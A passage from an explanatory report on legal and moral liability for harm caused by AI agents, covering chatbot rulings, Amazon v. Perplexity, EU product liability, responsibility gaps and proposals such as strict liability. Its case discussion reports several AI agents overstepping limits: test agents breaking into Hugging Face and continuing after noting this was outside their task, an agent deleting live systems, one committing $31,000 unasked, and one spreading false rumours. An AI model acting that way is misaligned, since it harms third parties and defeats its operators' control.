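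Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which neither is. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the outside firm that built it had used only accurate training material. The court regarded the chatbot as a tool under the company's control, and noted that the company had easily reprogrammed it after a complaint. It ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the costs of the consumer group that had complained. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

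The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. That goes further than the two cases, because the Canadian tribunal found a lack of reasonable care and the German consumer group sought an order to stop the claims rather than compensation for a patient.

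A second German ruling, also from May 2026, concerns a system that combines information from many sources. Google's AI summaries had described a publishing house as known for dishonest practices such as subscription traps. The regional court LG München I (2026) found that the summaries had linked the publisher to unrelated companies, a connection that none of the cited web pages made. The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements and refused to apply the legal protection that search engines and hosts have for other people's content. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that this did not excuse a false statement that was complete in itself.

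The court also considered that victims could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and that if Google were not directly responsible, victims might have no remedy against it unless a claim was obviously unlawful. The same reasoning could apply to an orchestrator that combines accurate reports from several agents into a false one, since the company that runs it may be the only one responsible for a false statement.

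The Munich ruling is an interim injunction that orders Google to stop making the statements and awards no damages. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that another German court took a different approach in a decision on AI answers.

### What the driver has to prove

The driver's simplest claim may be against the warehouse worker's employer, which is liable for the injury if the worker carelessly stacked the pallet too high. This claim does not involve AI, and the reason there were so many kettles does not affect it.

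The driver's claim is harder if the staff stacked the pallet exactly as a planning agent told them to. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, but software is not an employee and cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the driver would have to find a careless decision by a person or a company. He would need to show that the retailer owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury of a kind it should have foreseen.

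The duty is easy to establish because a company has to keep its warehouse reasonably safe for visitors. To decide whether the retailer took reasonable care, a court would compare its conduct with that of a sensible company in the same position. The driver could cite official guidance, published accounts of earlier failures and the retailer's own test results. A company that saw its agent suggest dangerous stacks in testing and deployed it anyway would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

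Causation can be less obvious. Suppose the driver complains that no person reviewed the agent's plans. He has to show a more than 50% chance that a reviewer would have prevented the accident. If reviewers notice dangerous instructions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, 13.6% of the time, the retailer can reply that a reviewer would probably have missed this one. The driver would do better to complain that the software had no maximum stacking height, since a fixed limit would almost certainly have stopped the plan.

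The retailer might also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. English courts usually ask whether a company should have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. If the retailer should have foreseen that a bad plan could bring a pallet down on someone, it did not also have to foresee the confusion over cartons.

These rules are less useful to the retailer. Courts in England and many US states seldom allow a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, such as money spent on surplus kettles, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. Moffatt could recover his money because the airline had given him information he reasonably relied on. A retailer that has no contract with the underlying model's developer would usually struggle to make a similar argument.

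### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the accident happened in California, neither the retailer nor its AI vendor could use this defence, but each could still argue that the other was at fault.

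Under the law, the driver would still have to prove negligence or another recognised ground for his claim. The retailer could still present evidence that the pallet would have fallen anyway, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, had warned that it risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill only removed a theoretical defence that no defendant appeared to have used in California and that probably would not have worked.

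The law's effect depends on how courts treat foreseeability. The committee's analysis of an earlier version cites the view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A company may therefore be able to argue that no reasonable company could have predicted the harm, which is much the same as arguing that the agent acted on its own.

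### Defective software in the European Union

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. It was long unclear whether software counted as a product in Europe. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

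Suppose the accident happened at a warehouse in Germany. The driver could claim against the developer of the planning agent, even though he had never dealt with that company. The directive prevents the developer from limiting its liability to him by contract. The retailer could not use the directive to recover the cost of the surplus kettles, because the directive compensates only individuals. Individuals can claim for injury, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they never use for work.

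A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether it keeps learning after release and how it foreseeably interacts with other products. For example, a planning agent may work well alone but become dangerous when another agent gives it weights in pounds instead of kilograms. But a single bad decision does not necessarily prove a defect. If an agent errs far less often than a careful human planner, its developer can argue that people were not entitled to expect it to be perfect.

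The developer has most of the evidence, so under the directive a court can also order it to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the driver presents enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

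A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If the driver would still find it excessively difficult to prove his case after the developer has disclosed its evidence, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The developer can then try to prove the opposite. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the driver can claim the full amount from any of them.

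Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there may have to rely on its old rules until it acts, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An agent released before the deadline may remain under the old rules, though a later update could lead to a dispute over whether it is still the same product.

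The US has no single equivalent because product liability law varies by state. DLA Piper notes that people there are already suing AI companies over alleged harm to mental health, mainly on product liability theories.

### Regulation and discrimination

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for high-risk AI systems, but it gives victims no right to compensation. The Munich court found that the only remedy the Act added for the publisher was a complaint to a regulator. The Act could still help an injured person indirectly, because a court may presume that a system was defective if those safety duties were breached.

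That help will come later than planned, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. An agent that only orders kettles would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

Discrimination law can apply to companies that supply software, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Workday sells software that many US employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

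In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the main part of Derek Mobley's case against Workday to proceed. It reasoned that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which they traditionally did themselves, so Workday could be liable as their agent. "Agent" here has its legal meaning and refers to the company, not its software. In May 2025, the court allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

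Mobley does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Under US law, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. Suppose the retailer uses an agent to hire warehouse staff, and the agent shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and US agencies have long treated a figure below 80% as a warning sign. The retailer would then have to show that its criteria were necessary for the job. The statistics may be enough to start such a claim, which avoids much of the difficulty of tracing an agent's reasoning.

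### Who visited Amazon's website

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the most prominent US appeal ruling on an AI agent so far, but it settles much less than some summaries imply. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a district court temporarily banned the assistant from the store.

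On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Judge Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the law requires. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity and received instructions on what to do next, but Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed the site, using the assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

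The opinion expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including claims for negligence and other civil wrongs. It also leaves open whether a company with more control over its assistant might count as the one gaining access. If the assistant bought 1,000 televisions by mistake, the ruling would not determine who had to pay for them.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), advises AI companies not to treat the decision as general permission, since a website owner can still sue for breach of contract or unfair competition. It gives the example of the data company hiQ, which won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the same hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

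The ruling may also shift attention to users. Eric Goldman, the internet law professor whose blog published McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks in a comment whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. The court confirmed that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service for users. So if the supplier's terms prohibited AI agents, the retailer could breach them by sending one, whatever its vendor had promised.

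On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

OpenAI's July test raises a different problem under the hacking law, which punishes intentional access. No customer was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so nobody could describe them as a user's tool, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack either. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, and Hugging Face could use the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June as evidence of a lack of care.

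### When several companies' agents are involved

The cases about chatbots and AI summaries were fairly simple because one company had offered the system to the public. The driver likewise does not need to know whether the retailer's forecasting agent, orchestrator or planning agent made the mistake. He can claim against the retailer if it was careless in running any of them.

Proof becomes much harder when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose one of three companies must have caused a driver's injury, and the evidence makes each equally likely. The chance that any particular company did it is about 33%, but a court normally requires more than 50%, so the driver could lose against all three.

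Courts have made exceptions for similar cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and he could not tell whose shot had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. This approach would help the driver only if he could show that all three companies had been careless. Courts in some countries also relax the usual test when each of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. They might treat the duplicate orders that filled the warehouse in the same way.

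In the carton mix-up, each company may have tested its own agent properly, so perhaps nobody was careless. A court might decide that a sensible company would also have tested the connection between the agents. Otherwise, a negligence claim fails against both companies. The driver could still try a product liability claim, while a business that had lost only money would usually have to rely on its contract.

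Claimants also need evidence from companies that have little reason to help them. A court can only order a company to hand over logs that it kept. The best tracing software misses the exact faulty step almost half the time, so the driver would probably have to pay an expert. If his claim is worth £5,000 and the expert costs £10,000, he may never sue. Where agents interact in an open setting, he may not know whom to sue.

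The developer of the underlying model is often the hardest party to hold liable. It may have no contract with the driver or the retailer, and it can argue that the vendor changed the model, the retailer gave it the wrong tools, or the supplier sent it bad data. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for these developers.

### Whether ordinary law can cope

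Many lawyers think courts can handle agents with the rules they already have. The California committee cites Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet, like horses, didn't need its own body of law because general principles could deal with most new problems. The committee adds that people suing over AI have usually been able to point to human decisions, such as a careless design. The Canadian and German cases support this view, since the courts used existing law to reject the idea that a chatbot was to blame. But none of those cases required the courts to work out which of several companies' agents had caused the harm. The committee accepts that causation may become harder to prove as AI systems behave less predictably.

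The US administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Former White House AI adviser David Sacks also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

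Lawsuits have some advantages over detailed rules. A court can look at what a company did, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them before a regulator knows about the problem. But the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Members of Congress from both parties have drafted bills to make developers liable in more cases.

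Even where the law makes someone liable, the threat of a lawsuit deters harm only if victims can prove their claims. Suppose a company's agents cause £1 million of harm a year, and a £500,000 safeguard would prevent all of it. If every victim could prove a claim, the company would save money by installing the safeguard. But if scattered evidence lets victims recover only 20% of their losses, the company pays £200,000 a year and saves £300,000 by not installing it.

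## Whether responsibility can go missing, and proposals to prevent it

Suppose the injured driver loses in court because every company took reasonable care. His injury may have been an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers think learning machines also cause more troubling harms, where it seems someone should answer for the harm but blaming anyone would be unfair. They call this a responsibility gap.

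### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term. The argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, some of the things a learning system does.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those things.

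Matthias defends the first two steps. He leaves the third aside because he is concerned with the people around the machine, but *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) includes it when summarising the debate. The usual reason for the third step is that software cannot meaningfully be punished.

The first step fits how people usually divide responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected it.

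When a machine learns, it can fail in ways for which no one is clearly responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A lift that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so a better engineer could not have removed them all. The manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, but Matthias thinks such a statistic does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. A human expert could check every decision, but people often use such machines because no expert is available.

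The purchasing agent fits this description only in part. Language models usually stop learning before customers use them, so the vendor can test the model it sells. But nobody can predict everything the model will do by inspecting it, and the agent's behaviour also depends on notes and messages that change every day.

### Blame for taking the risk

The second step looks weaker if people can deserve blame for taking a risk. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but he is to blame if he hits one. Similarly, a retailer that knows one large order in 1,000 goes badly wrong and still sets no spending limit cannot excuse itself by saying it did not foresee this particular order. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a different question.

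A column on AIhub argues that talk of "autonomous behavior" hides such choices. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, people have already defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This fits PocketOS well, where people at the company and its hosting provider had made the choices that let one request delete everything. But people are to blame only if they chose badly. If the retailer tested its agents thoroughly, set sensible limits and was unlucky, a responsibility gap remains, though it is much smaller than Matthias suggests.

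Blameless harm is also not new. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "deflationists" for philosophers who think existing institutions can handle such cases, and "fatalists" for those who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed.

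The deflationists' view is convincing when an agent misreads a number and orders too many kettles. It is less convincing for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. We would condemn a person who did that, so a victim is unlikely to accept that the attack was just bad luck.

### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

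*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses another reply, that agents act in partnership with people. Users and developers both supervise an agent, so they can share responsibility for an action that neither fully controlled. *The Accountability Horizon* describes two related ideas. One is vicarious responsibility, as when a parent apologises and pays for a window that a child broke. The other is a duty to put things right and prevent the same thing from happening again.

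The head of purchasing could take on these duties in advance, which would settle who has to respond to the driver. This would not refute the fourth step of the argument, because she still would not deserve blame for what the agents do. The arrangement is fair only if she was free to refuse it and has the power to change how the agents work.

A company can owe compensation without being to blame, as in product liability. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, although he mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of blameless accidents. A driver who has lost wages needs the money whether or not anyone behaved badly. But a company that treats compensation as a routine expense may never explain what happened, and some victims want punishment for a wrongdoer as well as money.

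### Many small contributions

Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people each contribute a little. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this the problem of "many hands". An agent's action may depend on the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's output, the results from its tools and messages from other agents.

Suppose ten teams each build one part of the retailer's system, and each part has a 1% chance of a serious failure. The company's limit is 2%, so every team has stayed within the rules. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), far more than the company would accept for the system as a whole.

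Giessler's (2026) lecture slides describe a similar idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone has some responsibility but too little for it to have any effect. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a paper in the journal *Digital Society* on a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agentic workflow. That paper's framework is conceptual. It explains how the loss could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

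Inside one company, the remedy is fairly simple. The retailer can make somebody responsible for the 9.6% and give them authority to reject parts even when those parts pass their own tests. If the retailer and the supplier run a system together, no one has that job unless their contract creates it.

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) proposes that in a chain of agents, whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible, because they could have refused it. An agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the chain. Under this rule, the supplier in the carton mix-up would be responsible for acting on "1,000" without asking for the unit.

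The rule is clear and does not require proof of what a model intended. But the last person who could have refused may know the least. The clerk who loaded the lorry, for example, could also have refused, but he had seen only a valid order.

### When the nearest worker takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a problem that is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap: the "moral crumple zone", in which a worker near an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. This protects the system and the people who built it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. For example, a buyer might lose her job over the 10,000 kettles because she was on duty, even though the agents took 1,000 actions an hour and she had time to check only 30.

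*From Tool to Agent* (2026), by Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, describes conditions in which responsibility could go missing. The researchers interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used at work, and found that the systems played three roles. An assistant helps a professional, such as a doctor, who still makes the decision. An arbiter makes the decision, such as refusing a loan, and leaves the worker to explain it to the customer. A manager sets a default, such as a work schedule, and workers have to justify any departure from it.

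Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain answerable for decisions that the AI now partly or fully makes. According to SmarterArticles, the problem was worst when the AI was an arbiter. One finance worker said that the system decides, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." These workers needed reasons they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

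The interviews show that the asymmetry exists, but not how common it is. The researchers chose contrasting cases and did not interview customers or the managers who bought the systems. The workers used decision-support tools, not teams of agents. A separate field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July, likewise found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

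The usual advice to companies could make this worse. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that of the 29 respondents, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed to some degree. Many of those who agreed worried that companies would blame the agent to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine to treat agents as autonomous when the stakes are low.

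The result records the opinions of an invited panel and doesn't show that such governance has failed anywhere. The article's recommendations are more useful, though two of them are in tension. One is to name a person accountable for every decision, and the other is to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than establishing shared responsibility, and that a court or a newspaper will look for the named person first.

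The retailer can do both if the head of purchasing can lower the spending limits and stop the agents without asking permission. If she asked for a lower limit and the board overruled her, the record should include that too.

### Sorting agents by danger and ownership

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have proposed a scheme based on medieval English law about animals. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). A low-risk system with an owner, such as a city's advice chatbot, is called a Pomeranian. A dangerous one with an owner, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients, is a pit bull. Systems with no clear owner are foxes if they are low-risk and wolves if they are dangerous.

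Owners would pay for harm done by Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls would face closer regulation. Victims of a fox would usually get no compensation unless its creator had been malicious or extremely careless. The scheme gives regulators a simple way to decide where to act first, but it doesn't specify what a victim has to prove.

It also depends on knowing whether an owner exists. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) appears to discuss the same case and cites the programmer's account that the agent's operator came forward. Farrar compares the wolves to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running those agents and said so about a week after the attack ended. The agents in both examples had owners, but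 it was difficult to find out who they were.

### Where the agent left its task

Yao would divide responsibility by how the person and the agent were working together at the step that caused the harm. If the person controlled every step, the agent was a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products apply. If the person set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, or the person acted on the agent's advice, they were planning together. If the agent adopted an aim that nobody had given it, it had drifted.

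Yao illustrates joint planning with the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. He eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, who is not normally liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent agree to such a payment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

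Yao compares drift to an employee abandoning his duties to pursue his own business, for which the employer is not liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design. Yao applies this to a scenario, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, in which a companion chatbot gradually starts to encourage self-harm.

The main evidence would be a log of everything the person and the agent did. If the company controlling the log failed to keep it properly, a court could presume that the missing entries would have counted against the company. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep full records and to ask for confirmation before risky steps.

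The comparisons explain why the user might escape liability better than they explain why the developer should pay. A victim can sue a careless contractor or a wayward employee, but not an agent, so Yao has to rely on the design being defective. The 10,000 kettles are also an awkward case, because the retailer is both the user and the company that set the agent's permissions. Ordering them counts as joint planning, since it was a means of keeping the shops in stock, but the retailer would probably still bear the loss unless the vendor's software had no way to set a limit. Yao acknowledges that chains of agents will make the logs harder to interpret and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

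### Easier proof and strict liability

Yao also discusses a proposal to relax the test of foreseeability. A victim would have to show only that the company should have expected the general kind of failure that occurred, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. English courts already apply a similar test. Yao objects that the proposal does little to divide a loss among several companies, since all of them could have foreseen that an agent might go wrong.

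Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm. Yao cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the cost of advanced AI. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends making it possible to hold service providers liable, because they are often best placed to pay.

Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its agents. Suppose the retailer's warehouse agents save it £80,000 a year but cause injuries that cost £100,000 a year, even though it takes every reasonable precaution. The retailer would owe nothing under a negligence rule and would keep using them, but strict liability would leave it £20,000 a year worse off and give it a reason to stop. However, a company might also give up a useful system if it has to pay for accidents that other people could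 have prevented more cheaply.

Some members of Congress want to move in this direction. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways the developers did not intend, as Transformer reported in December 2026. The draft would seem to cover the driver, but it might not cover the retailer, because the retailer chose to use the agent that ordered its surplus kettles. The draft had one Republican backer and was not law.

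### Agents that obey the law, and agents as legal persons

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that the law impose duties on agents directly and require developers to build agents that obey them. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order from its principal. The article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. In high-stakes work, especially in government, a deployer might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. This would help most where officials have legal immunity and the threat of a lawsuit is weak.

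The proposal is meant to prevent harm and to complement the liability of the people behind the agent, so it does not provide a new source of compensation. It would not have prevented the excess kettle order, because ordering too many is legal. The article leaves open which laws agents should follow, and would let agents take some legal risks.

Legal personhood would go further by letting people sue the agent itself. Weinstock prefers to compare this to incorporation, since the law also gives certain rights to companies, which aren't human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for ways to hold accountable either the agent or an entity associated with it, such as its owner if one can be identified. A developer has less reason to be careful if it can leave debts to an agent whose account is empty than if it has to fund them itself.

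| Proposal | Who would pay | What someone has to prove | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by danger and ownership | The owner, if there is one | Who owns the agent, plus whatever the law already requires | Identifying owners and controlling dangerous systems |
| Yao's three kinds of interaction | User, deployer or developer | From the log, how the harmful step related to the task | Confirmation of risky steps and good records |
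| Relaxed foreseeability | Any company that was careless | That it should have expected this kind of failure | Precautions against known kinds of failure |
| Strict liability | Usually the developer or provider | That the agent caused the harm | Precautions, and less use of risky agents |
| Law-following agents | Whoever is liable already | In high-stakes uses, that the agent follows the law, before anyone deploys it | Agents that refuse illegal orders |
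| Legal personhood | The agent, from its own funds | That the agent broke a legal duty | Depends on who has to supply the funds |

### An agent with no identifiable owner

Suppose an anonymous person sets up an agent on rented servers, gives it some cryptocurrency and forgets about it. A year later, it is still trading. It offers the retailer 1,000 kettles, takes £20,000 in advance and delivers nothing. Weinstock compares agents that people leave running like this to stray dogs. He also expects chains with thousands of layers of agents, none of them linked to any person.

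**The Harvard scheme.** This agent can take people's money and has no known owner, so the scheme would class it as a wolf. Weinstock suggests that websites could require agents to carry a "collar", a credential that identifies their owner. A bank could turn away an agent without one, and a shop could let it browse but not buy. If the retailer's payment system had refused to pay agents without collars, the retailer would still have its £20,000. But a collar protects only people who have a chance to refuse an agent. Hugging Face never agreed to deal with the agents that attacked it, and they used stolen credentials. The scheme also gives victims nobody to sue after the harm is done.

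Under strict liability, the retailer could claim against the developer of the model inside the agent without finding the agent's owner. It would first have to identify the model, which may be difficult if the servers have been wiped. If the developer published the model for free and thousands of people have since modified it, the developer would be paying for the choices of strangers it could not choose or stop. It might then stop publishing models, which would also affect everyone who uses them responsibly. Exempting free models would avoid this, but would again leave the retailer without compensation.

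**Legal personhood** would allow a court to order the agent to repay the money even if no human came forward. If the agent had £3,000 left, the retailer would recover 15% of its loss, provided someone could seize the account. People could also exploit this by giving a risky agent very little money and leaving it legally liable. A law could require every agent to carry insurance, but an insurer would want to know who was behind the agent, and an agent that nobody controls is unlikely to buy a policy.

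Yao accepts that fault-based rules cannot help when the responsible party has no money, and suggests mandatory insurance or no-fault funds for such cases. A fund could pay the retailer without identifying the owner or the model. But a flat levy on developers would charge careless ones no more than careful ones. The fund could charge more for models that cause more claims, but it would then have to find out which model each agent was using.

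## Claimed benefits and what deployments show

Companies use AI agents despite the risk of losses because they expect them to save time and money, or to do work that would otherwise not get done. Teams of agents have produced some remarkable results, but many evaluations compare a team with a single agent that had far less computing power, which exaggerates the advantage of using a team.

### The claims and how to test them

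In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic writes that its models helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" and formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic also promotes running agents for long periods without people in *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the coding company Cognition. Cognition's Silas Alberti says its agent Devin can already watch a chat channel and start on a problem before anyone asks. He expects 90% of agent sessions to be proactive in a year or two. Supporters of agent teams also argue that agents can check one another's work. Reid and colleagues expect companies to become more efficient once they connect agents across departments.

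| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Teams finish sooner | The time one agent takes to do the same job equally well |
| Teams do what one agent cannot | One agent's failure at the job with the same total budget |
| Agents correct one another | Fewer errors than the same agents make when they answer separately |
| Agents can work for long periods without people | The success rate of all long runs, including abandoned ones |
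| Productivity rises | The value of usable work, minus the cost of models, supervision and repairs |

The budget matters because discussion is expensive. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. With K agents and T rounds, they call the model K × T times, and from the second round each agent also has to read the others' messages. AI companies measure and bill text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers one agent could give for the same number of tokens:

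KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

If the answer makes up half the tokens in a single question and answer, a debate among five agents over three rounds uses as many tokens as asking one agent the question 35 times. The debate should therefore be compared with a single agent that answers 35 times and chooses its most common answer. If a single agent does as well as the team with fewer tokens, the debate wasn't worth the extra computation. A better result from the team is convincing only if the single agent could use at least as many tokens.

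### How common teams of agents are

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that multi-agent systems would become "near-ubiquitous". A year later, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected their agents on purpose, except in software development. Many companies had several agents, but these interacted mainly by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code.

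Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, such as extracting facts from submitted documents or answering questions using a handbook. When one of these agents handed a customer to another, it passed on the entire conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues could not yet identify good uses for customer-facing agents with more freedom. Most of the agent startups they knew of also sold narrow agents.

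These findings come from conversations with selected companies rather than a representative survey. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, and the Australian government paid for the work. The companies included insurers and financial firms, which may be more cautious than most because of the rules they must follow.

Personal agents may be spreading faster, since consumers don't need a compliance department's approval. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA. That figure doesn't show how many of them use the agent for anything important. Personal agents are also starting to share work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes DoorDash software that lets several people's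 agents add food to one group order.

Anthropic advises against unnecessary teams of agents. In *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), it writes that customers sometimes choose a design because it sounds sophisticated, and recommends starting with the simplest one that could work. This advice is fairly credible because it goes against Anthropic's financial interest, since the company earns more when customers use more tokens.

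### Two giant proofs

The most impressive results come from mathematics. A written proof usually skips steps that an expert can fill in. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians expected formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

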